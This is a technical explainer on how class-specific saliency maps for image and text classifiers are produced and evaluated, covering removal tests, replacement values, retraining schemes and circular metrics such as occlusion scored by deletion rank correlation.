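# Fair evaluation of class-specific saliency maps and the problem of circular metrics

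## What is a class-specific saliency map, and what would make one correct?

A saliency map is a picture laid over an input, usually an image, that marks how much each part of the input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. (Vision scientists also use the term for maps of where people look, which are a different subject.) A class-specific map shows this for one chosen output class, so a single photograph can have one map for "cat" and another for "dog". Engineers use these maps to find out why a classifier made a mistake, or whether it was right for a good reason. The many methods for making them often produce different maps for the same input, and there is no known correct map to compare them against.

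### From image to probability

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image *x* and passes them through layers of arithmetic whose weights training has fixed. The last layer yields one number for each class *c*, the class's raw score or logit, written $S_c(x)$. Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

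Suppose a classifier has only three classes, and a photograph of a dog produces logits of 4 for husky, 3 for shih-tzu and 0 for tabby cat. The exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 1.0, which sum to 75.7, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

Every probability depends on every logit. If the shih-tzu logit fell from 3 to 1 and the other two logits, including husky's, stayed the same, the probability of husky would rise from 0.72 to 0.94. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore used the raw scores when searching for artificial images that a network would score highly for a given class, since a class's probability can be raised just by lowering the scores of other classes. Practice still varies, and *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, allows either quantity. The choice matters because a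 map of the probability mixes evidence for the husky with evidence against every other class.

### How methods draw a map

A saliency method takes an input, a model and a class, and returns a map with one number for each pixel or region. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) write method $\mathcal{E}$'s map as $M_c = \mathcal{E}(x,c)$, leaving the model implicit. The meaning of these numbers varies between families of methods.

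The oldest recipe for deep networks takes the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes as a pixel changes. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, where the size of each weight plainly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and there the derivative takes the place of the weight. Their map keeps the largest absolute derivative over a pixel's colour channels *k*:

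$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

One backward pass through the network computes the map. High values mark pixels where a small change would move the score a lot. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that taking the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

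Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies the derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$R_i^c = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) justifies the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Like the gradient alone, this estimate can miss information, because a unit inside the network that is switched off has a gradient of zero even when its being off is informative.

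Occlusion replaces the estimate with a measurement. One covers a patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the formula, in which $m_i$ is 1 on patch *i* and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and *f* is the output under study:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \odot (1 - m_i))$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs in this way. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. The measurement is direct, but it depends on the size of the patch. Ancona and colleagues found that their occlusion maps highlighted the main subject only when they used large squares.

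Grad-CAM works further inside the model. A convolutional network computes, layer by layer, a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and average the gradient of the class's logit $y^c$ over the *Z* cells of each one. That average is the map's weight. They then add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero (the ReLU function), so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

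$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The grid may be as coarse as 14 by 14 cells. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

RISE needs no access to the model's interior. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image *I* by *N* random masks $M_n$, each of which dims some regions and spares others, and average the masks, weighted by the class's probability on each masked image:

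$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

In the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, a pixel scores highly for a class if the model tended to give that class a high probability when the pixel stayed visible. Their main example is a photograph of sheep for which a network also predicted "cow". The "sheep" map highlights a white animal and the "cow" map a black one. They suggest that black sheep were scarce in the training data, a guess that could be tested.

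All five methods have the class somewhere in the formula. Attention rollout does not. It applies to transformers, networks that cut an image into patches (or a text into tokens) and at every layer mix information between positions according to a matrix of attention weights *W*. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, who devised it for text models, average *W* with the identity matrix, to allow for the connections that carry each position's content forward unmixed, and then multiply through the *L* layers:

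$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The map is the row of $\tilde{A}$ for the position that feeds the classifier. The calculation uses no logit, so the maps for "husky" and "tabby cat" are identical. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, calls rollout "by default class-agnostic", and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes the same point about rollout on images.

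A class-agnostic map can still do well in a test. Abnar and Zuidema had a network predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and blanked out words one at a time to measure how much each changed the probability. At the last layer, rollout reached a rank correlation of 0.71 with those effects, against 0.29 for raw attention. But this task has only two classes, and whatever raises the probability of one lowers the other by the same amount. Ignoring the class therefore does little harm to a method's score here, though it could do much more with a thousand classes.

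Including *c* in the formula does not guarantee that the map depends on the class in practice. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, starts from a target class, yet Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for the cat and the dog were nearly identical.

### Why a husky, and why not a shih-tzu

Even after a class is chosen, "why?" can be read in more than one way. A pointwise explanation answers "why a husky?", while a contrastive explanation answers "why a husky rather than a shih-tzu?". Elisha and colleagues, who give this example, argue that users often want a contrastive explanation but most methods offer a pointwise one.

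The three-class classifier shows how much pointwise and contrastive explanations can differ. Suppose that covering the dog's muzzle lowers the husky logit from 4 to 3 and the shih-tzu logit from 3 to 2. The muzzle is evidence for husky, since covering it lowers that logit by a full point, but it is not evidence for husky over shih-tzu, because the gap between the two logits is still one and the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on that gap. The probability of husky also barely changes, from 0.72 to 0.71, so a pointwise map of the probability would nearly miss the muzzle. A map that highlights the muzzle could therefore be right as a pointwise explanation of the husky logit and wrong as a contrastive one.

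### Why there is no answer key

Even when a model is fully known, a saliency map can be called correct only once someone has specified what it is meant to show. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient ranks the second investment far higher, at 10 against 1.05. But if someone puts 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, gradient times input reverses the order, giving 10,500 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Both results are valid, because the gradient shows where one more unit of money would add most, while the product shows where the capital came from.

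A second difficulty with a deep network is that no one can understand its reasons by reading its millions of weights, which is why people want a map. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, people cannot write out correct maps for others to grade against.

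Early work mostly judged saliency maps by how they looked. Selvaraju and colleagues did report numbers for Grad-CAM, including a rank correlation of 0.254 with occlusion maps, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, therefore overstates the problem when she says that nobody evaluated the first generation of gradient methods, including Grad-CAM, quantitatively. But the numbers support her broader criticism, because they score one unverified method by its agreement with another.

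### Faithful or merely convincing

Researchers use two standards to judge whether a saliency map is correct. One is faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what the model used, and the other is plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people expect the evidence to be. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing the two.

A faithful map can look wrong when a model relies on a confounder, something that happens to accompany a class in the training data without being part of it. The standard example is the horse classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), many horse pictures in a widely used image collection carried a photographer's copyright mark, which went unnoticed for years, and the classifier recognised horses by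 that mark. A faithful map for this classifier would therefore highlight the line of text in the corner, even though an unfaithful map that traced the horse would look much better.

A saliency map can raise the suspicion that the model used the mark, but confirming it takes another kind of evidence. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports the same effect in another network trained on a version of the same collection, but the confirmation it offers is also a saliency map with a bright corner. Selvaraju and colleagues came closer to confirming a similar suspicion about a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. When they checked the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses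 while keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The pattern of errors and the imbalance in the training images both support the maps. The gain in accuracy is weaker support, because better-balanced data might have helped whatever the maps had shown.

Plausibility is therefore a poor stand-in for faithfulness, and it fails where a map would be most useful. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relied on the road, a map that correctly highlighted it would score poorly against a hand-drawn box around the car. Accepting a plausible but unfaithful explanation can do more harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. They also doubt that strict faithfulness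 is attainable, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and would rather ask how faithful a map is and for which inputs.

Because saliency maps come with no answer key, researchers have tried to measure their correctness in five main ways. Removal tests delete or restore parts of the input in the order the map ranks them and record the model's output. Class-sensitivity tests keep the image fixed, change the target class and check whether the map changes. Sanity checks test minimum requirements for any sound method, such as that its maps should change when the model's weights are scrambled. Known-answer benchmarks use data or models built so that the designer knows which parts of the input can matter. Human studies measure whether maps match human judgement or help people do a task.

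A metric is circular if it favours a method because the two share an objective, an operation or an assumption, regardless of which parts of the image the model used. For example, RISE masks pixels and records the class's probability, as do the deletion and insertion metrics that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed alongside it. RISE may therefore score well on these metrics partly because of this similarity.

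## How do removal tests score a map, and how does the replacement value choose the winner?

A removal test treats a map as a ranking of the input's parts. If the map is faithful, removing the top-ranked parts should change the model's output quickly, and removing the bottom-ranked parts should change it slowly. But an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the tester has to replace each removed part with something, such as black, an average colour or noise. The replacement value can decide which method wins, as a model with two features shows.

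### From a map to a score

Suppose an input *x* has *d* parts, which may be pixels or larger patches, and a map puts them in the order *u*, most important first. Write $u_{1:i}$ for the first *i* parts in that order, $\neg u_{1:i}$ for all the others, and $\Pi(x, U)$ for the input after the tester has replaced the parts in the set *U*. With *f* as the model's score for the chosen class, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define deletion and insertion as:

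$$\mathrm{Del} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, \neg u_{1:i})\big)$$

Deletion starts from the intact image and replaces its parts cumulatively, from most to least important. A low score summed over all steps is good because it means the score dropped early. Insertion starts from a fully replaced image and restores the parts in the same order, so a high total is good. Most papers plot the score against the fraction of the image removed or restored and report the area under the curve, which ranks methods the same way as the total.

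Many maps are much coarser than the image. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) describes tests in which each cell of the map stands for a square block of pixels. Deletion blacks out one block at a time. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and sharpens one block at a time.

If both tests use the same replacement value, restoring the most important parts first produces the same images as deleting the least important parts first, in reverse order. Some researchers therefore drop the names deletion and insertion and speak of removing the most or least influential features first.

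Research on text models uses a related pair of metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed them for a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Let *r* be the words an explanation selects, $x \setminus r$ the text without them, and $f_{\hat y}$ the probability of the class the model originally predicted:

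$$\mathrm{Comp} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x \setminus r), \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(r)$$

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If the probability falls to 0.40 without the word "gripping", that word has a comprehensiveness of 0.50. If the model gives "gripping" alone a probability of 0.85, the word's sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good, but so is *low* sufficiency, because it means the selected words alone produce nearly all of the model's confidence.

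A saliency map scores every word but sets no cut-off for how many to select. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, therefore average over several cut-offs. They keep the top 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words to measure sufficiency, and remove the same shares to measure comprehensiveness.

All four metrics usually track only the class the model predicted. They would not penalize a method that returned its map for that class no matter which class the user asked about.

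### Only the order counts

None of these formulas contains the saliency values, which the test uses only to put the parts in order. Gomez and colleagues rescaled one map's values without changing their order, producing four maps that ranged from a broad glow to a small bright spot. All four had identical deletion and insertion scores, though a person looking at them would form quite different ideas of how much of the image mattered.

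To test the values as well, they measured how closely each block's saliency followed the change in class score when that block was removed or restored. On a ResNet50 convolutional network trained to identify bird species, RISE reached a correlation of 0.57 during deletion, while Grad-CAM and its relatives reached 0.32 to 0.36. During insertion, all these correlations were slightly negative. So a region's brightness is a poor guide to the size of its effect, at least along these particular sequences of images. But a region's effect can depend on which blocks have already been removed, and a map with one fixed number per region cannot match an effect that changes from stage to stage.

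### Two features, two winners

Suppose a model with two features computes $f = 3a + b$, and the input has $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, so the score is 8. The gradient is 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so the gradient method ranks *a* first. Gradient times input gives 3 for *a* and 5 for *b*, so it ranks *b* first.

| What removal does | Order | Score at each step | Better method under deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
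| Sets the feature to 0 | *b*, then *a* | 8, 3, 0 | Gradient times input |
| Sets the feature to 0 | *a*, then *b* | 8, 5, 0 | |
| Lowers the feature by 1 | *a*, then *b* | 8, 5, 4 | Gradient |
| Lowers the feature by 1 | *b*, then *a* | 8, 7, 4 | |

The model, the input and both maps are the same, and only the meaning of "remove" has changed. With insertion, the winner still depends on the replacement value. Starting from zeros, restoring *b* first gives outputs of 0, 5, 8 and restoring *a* first gives 0, 3, 8, so gradient times input wins again. Starting from the lowered features, restoring *a* first gives 4, 7, 8 and restoring *b* first gives 4, 5, 8, so the gradient wins again.

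In a linear model, if feature *i* has weight $w_i$ and removal changes its value from $x_i$ to $r_i$, the score falls by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, regardless of any changes to the other features. The best deletion order removes the features with the largest falls first. When $r_i = 0$, the fall is $w_i x_i$, which is gradient times input. When removal subtracts the same amount from every feature, the falls are proportional to the weights, which are the gradient. Replacing each feature with its average in the training data favours a third ranking, by weight times the difference between the feature's value and that average. Each ranking is correct for some question about the model, so the test favours the method whose implied replacement value matches the one used in the test.

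Picard and colleagues prove two propositions of this kind. The first applies to any linear model when features are removed by setting them to zero. Gradient times input is then optimal, and so are occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients. All four rank the features in the same order. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs.

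Their second proposition states that when removal adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each feature, the methods with the lowest deletion score are the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The sign is wrong as printed. Such noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average, so disturbing a feature with a positive weight raises the score, and disturbing the *smallest* weights first gives the lowest total. In the two-feature model, raising each removed feature by 1 gives 8, 9, 12 for *b* first and 8, 11, 12 for *a* first, so the gradient, which ranks *a* first, gets the worse score. The proposition does hold for noise that lowers features on average, and if the noise averages zero, every order has the same expected score. Their larger point still holds, because the table above shows it without any noise.

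### The same trouble in real networks

A deep network is not linear, and no such formula predicts which method a given replacement value will favour, so Picard and colleagues measured the effect. They used a ResNet50 to compute deletion scores for over 15 methods on more than 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They then repeated the scoring with other replacement values. In some runs they filled the removed pixels with noise or a single colour, such as black or the dataset's average colour. In others they shuffled pixels within the image or scrambled part of its frequency spectrum. The ranking of methods changed a great deal with the replacement value.

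Insertion looked better than deletion at first, because its ranking of methods on the ResNet50 stayed much the same across 11 replacement values and 14,000 explanations. We would not expect this from the linear result, where insertion depends on the replacement value just as deletion does. Picard and colleagues attribute the stability to the kind of image that contributes most to the insertion score. At each step, they measured how far the altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to it.

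This makes sense because the two tests start from different images. Deletion starts with the real photograph and accumulates most of the area under its curve while the score is still high. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, so it favors methods that return the network to images like those it was trained on in the fewest steps. These may be much the same methods whether the starting image is black or noise. Stable rankings are therefore weak evidence for insertion, since the stability may come from a bias that all the replacement values share. On a vision transformer, insertion rankings varied somewhat more.

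### Why strange images are a problem

Removal tests produce many out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Gomez and colleagues plotted the ResNet50's internal representations of 100 bird photographs as they deleted more of each image. With 40% of the image blacked out, the representations were already well away from those of ordinary photographs. Blurring also moved them away, though apparently less far.

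Removing or blurring pixels can change a network's prediction even when most of the image's content remains visible. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found this when they altered randomly chosen pixels. In their later comparisons, the altered photographs received labels such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain". *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a random map among the real ones to test for this effect, and found that isolated missing pixels and the loss of evidence both lower the score. A method that produces speckled maps might therefore do well on deletion because scattered missing pixels disturb the network, wherever they are.

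Researchers disagree about what is wrong here. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) made influential the usual complaint that one cannot tell whether the score fell because evidence disappeared or because the image became strange. Hase and colleagues think this is not quite right. They argue that the cause of the drop is clear for a particular trained model, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed, and that a model for which the altered image was normal would be a different model.

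Their own objection is that a model's output on strange inputs depends on things nobody means to measure. If a language model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and a test removes each word by substituting a special "mask" symbol, every altered input is the same lone symbol, which never appeared in the training data. The model's output for it comes largely from its random starting weights and its designers' settings. A map or metric that uses this output partly reflects those weights and settings, though readers will think it reflects what the model learned. This seems the better argument, because it explains why a test can be perfectly repeatable for one model and still mislead.

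### Removing evidence without making the image strange

A good replacement value would remove the evidence and leave an image that still resembles the training data. Picard and colleagues compared the common choices on both properties and found that those that lowered the network's logits most also pushed the image furthest from the training data. The replacement values were also not neutral, since a ResNet50 often predicted some class with high confidence when given an image made only of them.

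An obvious remedy is inpainting, which uses a generative model to fill the gap with realistic content, but Picard and colleagues object that this may restore the evidence the test meant to remove. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map ranks the snow highest, so the test cuts out the snow, and the inpainting model uses the surroundings to fill the gap with more snow. If the test cuts out the dog instead, the gap may also fill with snow, which adds to the evidence for "husky". Picard and colleagues also show two different masks, one random and one structured, that led to nearly the same picture after inpainting. The maps behind those masks would get the same deletion score.

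They conclude that a replacement value should depend on the model but not on the image. Their proposal is to search for an image that produces zero activity in the network's second-to-last layer, so that the logits contain only the last layer's constant terms. To keep the result from looking too artificial, they hold the strengths *r* of its spatial frequencies at natural values and adjust only the phases $\varphi$. With $f_\ell$ as the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ as the inverse Fourier transform, the search is:

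$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|_2^2$$

Pixels from this image removed more information for a given amount of strangeness than the standard choices did. The search may not find the best solution, according to the paper, and each network needs its own image. Under the linear rule, the winning order is still determined by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, whatever image supplies the replacement values $r_i$, so a method that happens to measure importance relative to that image will come first. A better-motivated replacement value makes it easier to defend what the test measures, but it doesn't make the test neutral.

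### Can a combined score cancel the choice?

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, hoped to remove the dependence on the replacement value through the scoring formula. They built 40 versions of the removal test on 100 ImageNet images by combining five kinds of replacement, four patch sizes and two networks. Removing the most influential patches first gave 17 different rankings of the same methods, and removing the least influential first gave 23. With replacement patches taken from random training images, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods when the most influential patches were removed first, but last when the least influential were. With patches from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, the two ranks swapped.

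Someone who wanted a particular method to win could, as they observe, simply pick a version of the test that favours it.

Their remedy starts from a control map. Let *R* be the average score when patches disappear in random order, and let MIF and LIF be the average scores when the most and the least influential patches go first. A good map pushes MIF below *R* and holds LIF above it. The symmetric relevance gain, or SRG, adds the two improvements:

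$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - \mathrm{MIF}) + (\mathrm{LIF} - R) = \mathrm{LIF} - \mathrm{MIF}$$

The random level *R* cancels, which helps because *R* varies a lot with the replacement and limits how much either half of the test can show. If random removal barely lowers the network's score, LIF cannot rise far above *R*, and if random removal ruins the score at once, MIF cannot fall far below it. Across the same 40 versions, SRG gave only 7 different rankings, and the remaining differences were between neighbouring methods low in the order.

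Picard and colleagues tested SRG with 12 methods and 10 replacement values and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' result to the replacements used in that earlier study, which they think removed too little information. The two studies' counts are hard to compare because Blücher and colleagues ranked about half as many methods, and a shorter list has fewer possible orders. But the two-feature model suggests that Picard and colleagues are right in principle. Using totals instead of averages, zeroing gives gradient times input an SRG of 5 − 3 = 2 and the gradient an SRG of −2. Lowering each feature by 1 reverses the signs. Subtracting the two curves cancels the level of random removal, but the replacement value still determines which feature causes the larger fall.

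SRG probably reduces disagreement among similar replacement values, but this does not justify testing with only one. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024), for example, adopted SRG as the more reliable measure and replaced pixels with the average colour alone, so its rankings may hold only for that colour.

The two groups also interpret the same fact about inpainting in opposite ways. Blücher and colleagues treat a high *R*, the probability of the original class after random removal, as a sign that the altered images are reliable, and the diffusion model gave the highest values. But *R* can stay high either because the network copes well with the altered image or because the evidence is still in it. *R* alone cannot separate the two cases, and the husky in the snow would be an example of the second.

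Their final comparison shows how much a matching replacement can raise a method's score. It included Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over many combinations of other patches being present or absent, and so need their own replacement value for absent patches. Shapley values had an SRG of 0.47 when the test and the method filled patches in the same way, and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. The best method that does not remove patches, layer-wise relevance propagation, scored 0.35. It passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units that contributed. Shapley values scored higher even with the worst mismatch, but their lead of 0.05 was then smaller than the 0.07 they gained from matching.

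### Retraining the network

If the problem is that the network has never seen altered images, one can train it on them. The best-known version of this test is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), by Hooker and colleagues. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with a constant, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the method is supposed to be. Because the new network was trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity can no longer explain the fall.

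Retraining takes a lot of computing time. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used only three, but testing eight methods at five shares still required 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so it used a dataset of tiny images instead.

ROAR also changes what is being tested, because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which may use evidence that the original ignored. Suppose a photograph shows two equally good signs of a husky and the original network used only one. A faithful map marks that sign, but after the tester removes it, the retrained network learns the other and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features.

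Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that many popular methods did no better than random removal under ROAR. They think ROAR is at fault, because a class-specific map can give negative values to parts of the object it explains. The classifier in the earlier example had logits of 4 for husky, 3 for shih-tzu and 0 for tabby cat. If a patch of fur contributes 1 to the husky logit and 2 to the shih-tzu logit, removing it would raise the probability of husky from 0.72 to 0.84, so a map of the probability correctly marks the fur as negative. ROAR removes the highest values first, so the fur stays in place and the new network can learn from it that the picture shows a dog.

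Their alternative to ROAR is to keep the top-ranked pixels, remove the rest and measure how well the network can still do. In tests on three small image collections, every gradient method they tried did worse than random under ROAR, while integrated gradients always came first under the reversed test. They count this as a success because they expect integrated gradients to win on theoretical grounds. That is a shaky standard, and the result may also come from the replacement value, which was the reference input of integrated gradients. The objection to ROAR does not depend on which method wins. They also cut the computation about a hundredfold by retraining only the last layer, on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the time. This makes the test feasible on ImageNet and leaves most of the original network intact.

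Another weakness of retraining is that it can favour blurred maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score by blurring the map. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that its own maps caught up with Grad-CAM's after smoothing. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information. A blurred map removes a whole region, while a speckled one leaves enough neighbouring pixels for the new network to recover the missing information.

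Hase and colleagues instead train the model on both the original texts and copies with most words removed at random, then explain that model. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but it means the test is run on the same model that performs the task. The method doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

### Hiding the hole

The outline of a mask can reveal the class. If a method cuts a bird-shaped hole out of every bird picture, a retrained network can learn to recognise the hole, and accuracy stays high although every pixel of the bird is gone. A method may therefore score worse because it traces the bird more accurately. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) addresses this leak with a test called ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills each missing pixel with a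 weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the edge of the hole is hard to detect.

Once the outline was hidden, retraining hardly changed the rankings. Rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. ROAD therefore skips retraining and needs far less compute than ROAR. The two procedures agree, but they could share an error, and Song and colleagues found the preference for blurry maps in ROAD as well. Filling from the neighbours also leaves a smoothed version of the surroundings in the hole, so it removes less than a flat colour would.

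The leak also occurs without retraining. When Blücher and colleagues removed segments that followed the outlines of objects and filled the gaps in simple ways, an ordinary network's confidence in the original class fell less than when they removed square patches.

### Painting in another class

The most ambitious repair replaces the evidence for one class with evidence for another. Cohen and colleagues take the 10 to 50% of the image that a map ranks highest and have an image generator repaint it as the network's second most likely class. If the map for "husky" is faithful and "shih-tzu" came second, repainting the marked area should change the prediction to "shih-tzu". A change to any other class, such as "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain", counts as a failure.

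For convolutional networks, the older tests (deletion, blurring and average colour) all ranked SmoothGrad first and often failed to separate real maps from random ones. Repainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, and clearly separated the random maps from the real ones. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad did well on the older tests because its scattered maps disrupted the network.

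Their test has biases of its own. The generator handles scattered single pixels poorly, so the procedure first averages each map over patches 16 pixels wide, which may favor methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM. The test works only for classes the generator can draw. It also stops at half the image, because beyond that the generator tends to paint in a second object. A successful change of class earns full credit only if the method's own map for the new class highlights the repainted area, or areas it had already marked for that class, so the score depends partly on the maps it is meant to evaluate.

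## What makes an evaluation metric circular?

A metric is circular when a method scores higher because it matches the test. In Blücher and colleagues' removal test, Shapley values scored 0.07 higher when the test filled in the removed parts of the image the same way the method did. The networks and images were the same, so the gain came from the match.

The clearest case is using deletion rank correlation to evaluate occlusion on text. Occlusion scores each word by how much the model's output drops when only that word is removed. Deletion rank correlation computes the rank correlation between these same drops and the saliency map's values. Occlusion gets a perfect 1.0 for every model because the metric compares occlusion's map with itself.

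Anyone could have predicted occlusion's score of 1.0 without running the model, so the score cannot be evidence that occlusion is better than other methods. It doesn't show that occlusion is wrong either, since 1.0 is the correct score if importance just means the effect of removing one word.

A metric can be circular in four ways, which can overlap. The saliency method may select its map using the metric's own score, or it may alter the input in the same way the metric does. The metric may use another explainer's map as its reference. Finally, the method and the metric may rest on the same untested assumption about what importance is.

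### Solving a metric

Computing a removal metric takes an input, a map and a model. A saliency method already has the input and the model, so it can try out maps until it finds one that scores well. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, build their argument on this. In their definition, a map $e^*$ solves a metric *m* on an input *x* if no other map scores higher:

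$$m(x, e^*) \ge m(x, e) \quad \text{for every map } e$$

Their first theorem states that occlusion solves two published metrics, deletion rank correlation and a check of whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted label. Occlusion gives the top rank to the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the predicted class. With two classes, the label changes once that probability falls below one half, so if removing any single word can change the label, removing the top-ranked word does.

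With three or more classes, the second half of the theorem can fail. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.50. Removing one word lowers this to 0.36 and leaves the other two classes at 0.32 each, so the label stays the same. Removing a different word lowers it only to 0.45 but raises "neutral" to 0.46, so the label changes. Occlusion ranks the first word higher, although only removing the second changes the label. Zhou and Shah's experiments have two classes, so this does not affect their results.

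No such shortcut exists for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but a search can come close to the best map. Zhou and Shah average both metrics over every cut-off, from no words to all of them, and subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness, since low sufficiency is good. The result depends only on how the map ranks the words. A sentence of 19 words, the average in their data, has 19! or about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ possible rankings, far too many to try.

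The score is a sum over the stages of removal, and each stage depends only on which words rank highest so far, so a beam search can build the order from the top. The search scores every word in first place, then tries every remaining word in second place. It keeps the 100 partial orders with the best running scores and repeats the process for each later place until every word has a rank. For 19 words, it examines at most 19,000 partial orders. It may discard the start of the best order, so it does not guarantee the maximum score.

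Zhou and Shah ran the search on a RoBERTa language model trained to label sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. They compared the search with a random control map and five existing methods, including LIME and SHAP. LIME deletes many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

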